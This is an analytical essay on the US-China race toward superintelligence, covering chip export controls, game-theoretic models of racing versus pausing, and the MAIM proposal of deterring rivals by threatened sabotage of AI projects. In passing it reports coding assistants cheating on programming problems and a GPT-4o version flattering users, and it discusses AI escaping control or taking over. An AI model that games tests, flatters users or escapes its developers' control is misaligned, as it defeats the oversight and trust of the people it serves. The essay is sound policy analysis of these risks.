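A supporter of racing can reply that some developers are more careful than others, and that the most important risk is the one run by whoever reaches superintelligence first. Suppose a careful country would run a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it got there first, and its rival would run a 20 per cent risk. If the careful country races and has a 70 per cent chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 per cent. If it stops, the rival wins and the risk is 20 per cent.

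On these numbers racing is safer, but they don't account for competition making both countries less careful. If racing makes both countries hurry and doubles their risks, the total risk rises to 26 per cent and stopping becomes safer. Racing is safer only if hurrying raises each country's risk by less than about 54 per cent. A government that fears its rival's victory for other reasons would accept a larger increase.

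### Using chip exports to keep a lead

A country can protect its lead by denying its rival the hardware. Developers train and run advanced AI on large numbers of specialised chips, and Amodei calls these chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck. The United States began restricting these exports to China in October 2022 and has tightened the limits since, though not steadily. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

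Under the controls, Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best chips but could rent them in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this gap. BIS (2026) called the hardware "super intelligence (SI)" chips, meaning ordinary AI chips. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had announced an order in September replacing the term "artificial intelligence".

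Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The same applies to data centres serving companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries, because it is based on where the parent company has its headquarters.

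Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large job between linked sites. Companies already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of fears that buyers there would divert them, although it excludes many sales to American companies.

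Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* gave a similarly bleak account, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap with competitors could reach nine months.

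These are forecasts from the first weeks of the rule, and the details about Moonshot and the delay at Z.AI come from anonymous sources. Chinese companies are also finding ways to build capable models with fewer resources. Three days before the report on Moonshot, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

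China could also make its own chips. Aschenbrenner, who supported the controls, thought the chips it could already produce were good enough, though they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. By his figures, manufacturing made up less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips made up 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the manufacturing cost would add less than a quarter to the total cost of a data centre. He was less sure how many chips China could make. Amodei thinks quantity is the real constraint and that China is several years behind. Chinese companies' continued reliance on rented American chips supports his view.

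Even so, Amodei expects the controls to gain a few years at most, because he thinks China will eventually build what it needs. His plan works best if powerful AI arrives within that time, though he would refuse to sell China the chips in any case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he credited the controls with much of the American lead. He proposed that democracies share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the democracies' standards, so access to chips could also serve as a bargaining tool.

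### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly so that the leader has room to slow down. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin, while a two-year lead would let it delay for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were safe, or move much of its compute to safety research. He called this "cashing in" part of the lead.

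How much of its lead a country can give up depends on how much it wants to keep. A country that is 24 months ahead and insists on staying 12 months ahead can give up 12 months, while one that is nine months ahead and wants the same margin can't give up any. The leader must also guess at its rival's progress, and a government that believes it is nine months ahead but might be only three would be wise to plan for three.

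Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of just months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. If a three-month lead were enough to win, a leader nine months ahead could in principle use six of those months for safety work. But it could lose the race if it misjudged its rival's progress, so it might prefer not to give up any of its lead.

The American lead over China belongs to several companies that also compete with each other. OpenAI cannot safely use up nine months of that lead if Anthropic or Google is only weeks behind. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies. In his June essay, he called for independent testing of the most powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones.

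He had already explained in January that such rules are hard to pass because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes even the simplest restraints difficult to impose. He called this "the trap". A leader that waits gives up those earnings no matter how far behind its rivals are.

So far, leading China has not made American companies noticeably more patient. Writing in 2025 in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepted that better testing methods explained some of the change, but he thought competition did too, because companies were still releasing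 models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

The government has not pressed AI developers to wait either. When Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump answered that he wanted to keep the American lead. ABC News reported that Trump thought winning would help address the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but warned that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

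Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to use its lead to negotiate with China. Once it was certain to win, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology. China would have little choice by then, but it would be relying on a promise from a country powerful enough to break it. Aschenbrenner also expected strong incentives to attack the leader's data centres before it pulled ahead for good.

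### The argument that speed reduces miscalculation

Sarah Kreps makes a case for moving quickly that holds whoever wins. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals have or how they would react in a crisis. Progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, and states that cannot see it may assume the worst and act too early. Moving quickly would shorten this period and leave less time for such mistakes. Kreps compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

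She also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to forecast the economic effects of sanctions, or to work out how a rival might interpret a blockade. States and companies would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways of testing their assumptions. Rivals would be less likely to misread each other if their forecasts began to converge.

Kreps recognises that these systems could give wrong answers, and that leaders who trusted them too much could escalate a crisis by accident. She thinks armed forces should start testing the systems early, to learn how they fail before having to rely on them.

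Her argument requires rivals to be able to roughly follow each other's progress through published test results and signs of compute use. She describes this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides could be worse off. Racing for a lead makes that problem harder. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to lock down their research, and the leading ones already keep their strongest models private. A fast race run this way would shorten the uncertain period but increase the uncertainty during it.

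The benefit of speed also depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose each year of uncertainty carries a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous miscalculation. Cutting a 20-year wait to 10 years would lower the total chance from about 18 per cent to 10, which might justify some haste. If AGI is as close as Amodei thinks, cutting a two-year wait to one would lower the chance only from 2 per cent to 1, and developers would lose half their remaining time for safety work.

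## The case that racing harms the racer

A government can have purely selfish reasons not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the beliefs of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence are true, a race would probably ruin the country that entered it. A month before the paper appeared, a US congressional commission on relations with China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

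### What a supporter of racing has to believe

Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without that advantage, states could tolerate coming second, and governments that did not know about it would have no reason to race.

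The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI strengthened armies gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see the danger early and interfere. Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden, overwhelming advantage would bring three dangers, and that a country would have to survive all of them to win.

The first danger is war. A rival that understood what was coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, betting that a limited strike would not lead to all-out war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and there is no need to race against it. The project might stay secret, but its size, power use and supply chains would be hard to hide. The rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then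 the race is close and leaves no time for safety. Winning an early round does not end the danger either. The United States built the atomic bomb first, yet President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions make it worse and more likely. A system that could overpower any army could also overpower its developer's. If its abilities grew suddenly, engineers would have little time to adapt control methods that had worked on weaker systems.

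The last danger is that the United States beats China to a superintelligence that does obey, and the people in charge of it use it to overthrow the democracy the race was meant to protect. They might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services, and they would have the same advantage over their own country as over its rivals. The system would refuse to help them stage a coup only if its builders had made it put the constitution above its operators' orders, and a secret, hurried project is a poor setting for deciding how to do that.

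The danger of war is open to doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share most of these worries, but they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so be less inclined to fight over it. Such disbelief would also weaken the case for racing, since a rival government that doesn't believe in superintelligence is unlikely to be racing to build it.

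Katzke and Futerman object only to a race for superintelligence, and think the United States could pursue a general lead in technology without one. A bigger difficulty is that partially working systems make the two hard to separate. A company that improves its coding model for paying customers also gets closer to AI that can build its own successor, even if nobody has decided to race for superintelligence.

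### Dangers that remain if the AI obeys

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, look at a wider set of dangers. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- The people who control AI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
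- Rapid disruptions pile up until societies break down.
- People hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until they are no longer in charge.

Many supporters of racing hope that technical research will make AI safe. Even complete success would remove only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. Suppose each of the five risks, including this one, had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent, and removing the danger of AI with the wrong goals would lower it only to about 19 per cent. The true figures could be very different, and the risks are not fully independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, for example, that misuse might become more likely if AI proved easy to control.

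Addressing the other four dangers requires laws, treaties and changes in how institutions work. A legislature can use AI to draft a bill but still has to debate it, and two governments still need time to learn whether they can trust each other. A race shortens that time and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

Supporters of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to work with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the newest system stays below the level its developers can handle. Tests can show when a developer is nearing that level, but they are of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind. Racing also reduces how much safety work researchers can do with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. If the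 pace doubles, each generation is the best available for only half as long. More money for safety research could make up for this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people and compute towards capabilities instead.

### Corners that developers have already cut

Miles Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues offers evidence that competition makes developers less careful. Besides the shorter testing periods, he points to OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and to reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding assistants cheated on programming problems. These faults did limited harm, but he thinks the same carelessness will become more dangerous as AI improves and armed forces adopt it.

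Weak security is a more direct problem for a country trying to win, because rivals can steal the research it pays for. RAND researchers found that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers, although the companies expected to build extremely powerful systems within months or years. Hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024.

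Brundage also worries about a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading sent prices plunging within minutes. Two armies' automated systems could respond to each other so quickly that people would have no time to understand what was happening and intervene. Hotlines between governments might be too slow to help. He saw no public evidence in 2025 that governments had done much to prepare.

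Governments may also gain little speed by dropping safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards did not kill the car industry. Cars are a loose comparison, because carmakers were not racing to reach a technology that might be decisive a few weeks before their rivals. Abiri's main point, which does not depend on this comparison, is that a government that removes safeguards exposes its own population to propaganda and biological attacks made easier by AI, whatever happens to its rivals.

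Brundage thinks that countries would benefit from escaping this competition but that each still has an immediate incentive to cut corners, which sounds like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue that the race is instead a stag hunt, in which a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race.

### How the dangers change the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma and revise its payoffs three times. The table gives one country's payoffs, which they mean only as a ranking.

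| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back |

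For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the dangers alone do not change the best choice, and racing stops being better only once they add that winning may bring less than its supporters promise. They may understate their case, because they subtract the dangers only when both countries race. A country racing alone would also risk losing control of its AI. If that risk lowered its payoff from 4 to below 3, the payoff when both hold back, holding back would be better against a rival that also held back, even if winning brought everything its supporters hope for.

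Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided payoffs, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even quite poor monitoring would be enough.

This result depends on the payoff of 0 they chose for holding back alone, which makes domination by a rival only slightly worse than a mutual race. If domination were worth −20, a country would need to be about 72 per cent sure. Supporters and opponents of racing could agree about all its dangers and still disagree about how bad losing would be.

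### A model in which selfish countries pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models this comparison. Two countries, one ahead of the other, each choose to race to superintelligence or pause temporarily, and one of them eventually builds it either way. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses makes its AI completely safe but is less likely to win.

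| Outcome | Payoff to the winner | Payoff to the loser |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps control | 1 | 1 − *W* |
| Catastrophe | −*C* | −*C* |

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if both countries benefit equally to 1 if the winner takes everything. *C* is the cost of catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent partly because of a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome this bad.

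Let *r* be the 15 per cent risk, *q* the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, a country does at least as well by pausing too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*) × (1 − e^(−*r*/σ)) × *q* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is the better choice only when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*) × (e^(*r*/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

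For two equal rivals (*q* = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both countries race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a country a less clear advantage.

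The result is different if one country is well ahead. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice will pause even against a racing rival once *C* reaches about 2.9, but the country behind won't join it until *C* reaches about 3.1. Between those values the leader pauses while its rival tries to overtake, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

When *W* is 1, being dominated is worth 0, so a government that considers domination as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0. Two equal rivals that both hold this view will race. The model therefore supports a moratorium only for governments that would much rather be dominated than destroyed.

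Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same *C* and leave disagreement about it for future work. But each country's choice depends on its own *C*, so the conditions also show what could happen if the two disagreed. If the rivals are again equal, but country A puts *C* at 5 and country B puts it at 1, B races whatever A does. A would pause if B did, but it will not pause alone, so it races too.

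If A put *C* at 10, it would pause alone. Its chance of winning would fall from 50 per cent to about 18, but the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 15 per cent to about 12, because B would probably win and would still be taking the risk.

The model leaves out much that matters, including repeated choices and any extra recklessness when two countries race instead of one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and a 2023 declaration, signed by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park, that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Neither the poll nor the declaration shows that any government's *C* is above the threshold. Abiri describes governments moving away from such concerns since the declaration, with President Trump treating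 AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership.

### People who race and incentives to race

Katja Grace, a researcher who has long argued that AI is not clearly an arms race, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines a room of champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament, so anyone who wants a prize has the wrong strategy. In the same way, companies and governments can hurry to build AI even if hurrying is bad for them.

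She then imagines several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing another city pull in a horse is not a good reason to pull in a bigger one.

People use the race to justify putting others at risk, and to dismiss agreements on the grounds that nobody will stop. Both arguments depend on the incentives rewarding speed, and the fact that everyone is hurrying does not show that speed is rewarded.

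Grace's horse comparison does not establish whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and AI differs from the horse in two ways. First, partially working AI systems have already earned money, which makes the next system look safer than it may be. Second, soldiers hidden in a neighbour's horse would attack the neighbour first, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control in one country could threaten every country.

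### Whether China is racing to AGI

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, examines the claim that China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support for the claim in China's public statements, its investment or how it concentrated resources. In a 2026 version quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

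Some of those actors benefit from the story. Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. This is a reason to check the companies' claims, though it does not make them false.

China's government has put much of its public effort into using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, research and public services. A country could follow such a plan without trying to be first to AGI, although wide use of AI also gives developers money and data for better models.

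Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. American critics of a moratorium have used this as evidence that China would not stop. In October 2025, NBC News ran a report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". But a company's plans are weaker evidence of a national race than a state programme would be.

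Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in July 2025 that the United States was in a full race. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Rendall and colleagues added in October 2026 that the US government had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China.

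Some of this evidence is now out of date. The leading American companies keep their strongest models private, and in November the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced compute abroad. These measures may be sensible, but they give Chinese leaders more reason to believe the United States is racing against them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a project on the scale needed for superintelligence would be hard to hide. If they are right, the lack of visible signs of a secret Chinese government programme is some evidence that there isn't one, though it is still possible.

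### If the rival races anyway

A supporter of racing can accept all these dangers and still point out that most of them remain if only one country stops. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this reply, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The United States also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence in this case.

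That comparison leaves out the other two dangers they describe. If the American project also had an 8 per cent chance of starting a ruinous war and a 5 per cent chance of ending in a coup, its chance of avoiding all three would be 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 79 per cent. The total risk would be about 21 per cent, making restraint slightly safer. Racing can therefore be against the racer's own interest even when the risk of losing control is not enough by itself to make it so, but only if the other dangers are large enough.

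If China were certain to build superintelligence, the 20 per cent would become 100 and the government in this example would race at almost any risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They also argue that a country's conduct affects the odds, since racing can convince a rival that it has to race too. The evidence on China's government somewhat supports this argument, but the argument is less persuasive for Chinese companies, which have commercial reasons to keep going whatever the US government does.

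A country that holds back can also resume its work if it sees its rival start a crash programme, though it risks noticing too late. The reply is therefore much stronger against a permanent halt than against a pause that depends on what the rival does.

Some precautions make sense even against a rival that will not stop. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

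## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that does not want to race, but does not trust its rival to stop, could threaten to sabotage the rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. Each should therefore expect the others to sabotage any serious attempt, which would leave it little reason to try.

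"Superintelligence Strategy" argues for deterrence by threatened sabotage after rejecting the alternatives. It says a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be easy to see from space and easy to attack, and that China would be unlikely to wait for the United States to finish. It also argues that a voluntary moratorium would probably fail, because militaries want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. In its view, a treaty would fail without a threat of force, which sabotage would supply.

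### What would provoke an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states sabotage a rival's AI project only if it is an attempt to gain a monopoly on power. A rival has reason to fear such an attempt however it turns out, because everyone is in danger if the developer loses control of its superintelligence, and every other state is at the developer's mercy if it doesn't. A government can therefore want to stop the project without first settling whether superintelligence would obey its makers.

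Their clearest example is recursive self-improvement by a large population of AI systems with no people involved, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. They think a state that ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

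A state trying to stop this would not begin with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from the mildest response to the most severe:

- espionage, to find out what the rival is building
- covert sabotage, which slows the project without announcing an attack
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

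They thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. If both governments understand the escalation ladder in advance, the target of a cyberattack is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. A mild response also leaves time to negotiate before a severe one.

### Why states may already have the means and the motive

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as a situation great powers are already in, without needing a treaty to create it. Much of their argument depends on how vulnerable data centres are. Nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A government could build one underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could interfere before it was finished. Burying the chips would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees either. In *AI Deterrence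 Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Their evidence of motive comes from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The Chinese case also counts against their argument, because the United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

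Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the balance stable. They want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences so that each superpower's retaliatory missiles could get through. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and opening data centres to inspection, so that nobody attacks one that only serves consumers. They see the standoff as a temporary arrangement until states have better ways to check on each other.

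### How the threat differs from nuclear retaliation

The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | Retaliation after a nuclear attack | Sabotage before a rival finishes its project |
| What triggers the response | Missiles in flight | A judgement about what a rival's AI will soon be able to do |
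| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's society | Each side's AI projects |
| What the target loses | Its society | Its project, or some months of progress |
| What happens if a state waits for better evidence | It can still retaliate | It may be too late to act |
| How long the arrangement has to last | Indefinitely | Some years |

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 critique by Wildeford and Delaney, lists seven features that make MAD work, including a clear red line, an attack that everyone can see coming, certainty about who launched it, and retaliatory forces that survive it. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

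Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism does not apply, because a state under MAIM acts first instead of retaliating, so it does not need weapons that can survive an attack. The fear of sabotage can also deter a developer that would never find out who was responsible. This reply answers some of the objections but makes the ones about red lines and visibility more serious. A president who is unsure about a warning of nuclear attack can wait, because the submarines would survive to retaliate, but waiting to be sure that a rival is about to build superintelligence may mean losing the chance to stop it.

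In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

### Whether sabotage would cost enough to deter

A threat deters only if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than giving in. In a 2025 commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that sabotage meets this condition. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it.

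Suppose a project costs 1 and superintelligence would be worth 10 to its owner. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and destroys only the project, going ahead is worth 10(1 − *s*) − 1, so the threat deters only if *s* is above 90 per cent. Now suppose the project's unfinished systems earn back 0.8 of its cost before anyone attacks. Going ahead is then worth 10(1 − *s*) − 0.2, and the threat deters only if *s* is above 98 per cent. Once the unfinished systems cover the whole cost, even sabotage that was sure to succeed would not make the project a loss.

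An attacker could strengthen the threat by destroying more than the project. If sabotage also did damage worth 3, for instance by knocking out data centres that bring in the developer's revenue, a success rate of about 75 per cent would be enough to deter the developer. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare those data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would have good evidence of its intentions. That evidence is weaker than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, because a state that only feared sabotage would fortify its sites too.

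### How partially working systems blur the trigger

Fully automated AI research is hard to use as a clear line because developers approach it by degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished it from research in which AI only assists people. Anthropic's staff already leave most of the coding to AI. If they went on to hand over the choice of experiments, and later the checking of results, no single handover would look like the moment to start a conflict. Each would also have an innocent explanation, since a system that can do more of the work is a better product.

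Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", in which a state reaches a forbidden end by steps that are each too small to fight over. Suppose a rival has 20 steps left, and exactly one of them will give it a lead too large for sabotage to undo, but nobody knows which. An attack now would stop the project but has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as being dominated. The next step has only a 5 per cent chance of being the decisive one, so a government that judges one step at a time will wait. It would wait through 11 steps before the next looked riskier than attacking, and there is a 55 per cent chance that the decisive step is among those 11.

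A government that considered all 20 steps together would attack immediately, because on these assumptions doing nothing is certain to end in defeat. In reality, nobody can be certain that any step will be decisive. The rival might run into technical limits, or its lead might not matter, so a cautious leader has a defensible reason to wait a little longer.

The targets are as hard to define as the trigger. AI systems that do research can run on the same chips as systems that answer customers' questions, and a company can move chips from one job to the other without building anything. Attacking those chips would interrupt services that businesses and hospitals may depend on. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the target might see an attack on it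 as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger, but they do not think deterrence needs a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what a pilot would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

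In both examples, the threatened state gives up fairly little by staying well back from the line. Doing the same with automated AI research would sacrifice revenue, military tools and faster progress, so companies would have a strong incentive to find out exactly how far they could go.

### Whether intelligence services would notice in time

A state cannot sabotage a project it has not found or does not understand. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney separate two difficulties. A developer might hide its work underground or spread it over many sites. Even if the work happened in the open, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous the system was.

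American experience supports the second worry. The US government learned about the recent cryptographic weaknesses from the AI companies that found them. A foreign intelligence service would have had to steal the same information and then work out what it meant.

Delaney is more hopeful about espionage, because American companies probably could not stop China from following their technical work, but he is less confident that China would draw the right conclusions from what it learned. Spies can report what a system does now much more easily than what its successors will do, and many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If those methods do work, China could be taken by surprise despite having good intelligence.

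MAIM also depends on how quickly AI could improve itself into superintelligence. If it took days, rivals would have no time to respond, and if it took decades, they could probably keep up without attacking anyone. MAIM fits the cases in between. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the process at months to years. They report that David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears it could take only days or weeks. They answer that states could agree on earlier red lines with a wider safety margin. But an earlier line would be closer to ordinary commercial research, so a state enforcing it would raise more false alarms.

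False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in one year out of 20, and an intelligence service detects 90 per cent of real bids but wrongly reports a bid in 5 per cent of the other years. Over 200 years, it would detect 9 real bids and raise about 9.5 false alarms. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about half the time.

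Knowing that a rival had AGI would not be enough to decide how to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which China reached AGI before any American company. The participants wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a rival a durable advantage. Their own views on this affected how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI development but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

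### Whether a state would carry out the threat

The critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Mazarr says neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja want only to delay superintelligence for some years, which would not require destroying a country's whole AI industry. Several modest delays could add up to that, but each new attack would give the target another reason to retaliate.

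Mazarr also objects that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack, leaving the threat weakest when a rival most needed it.

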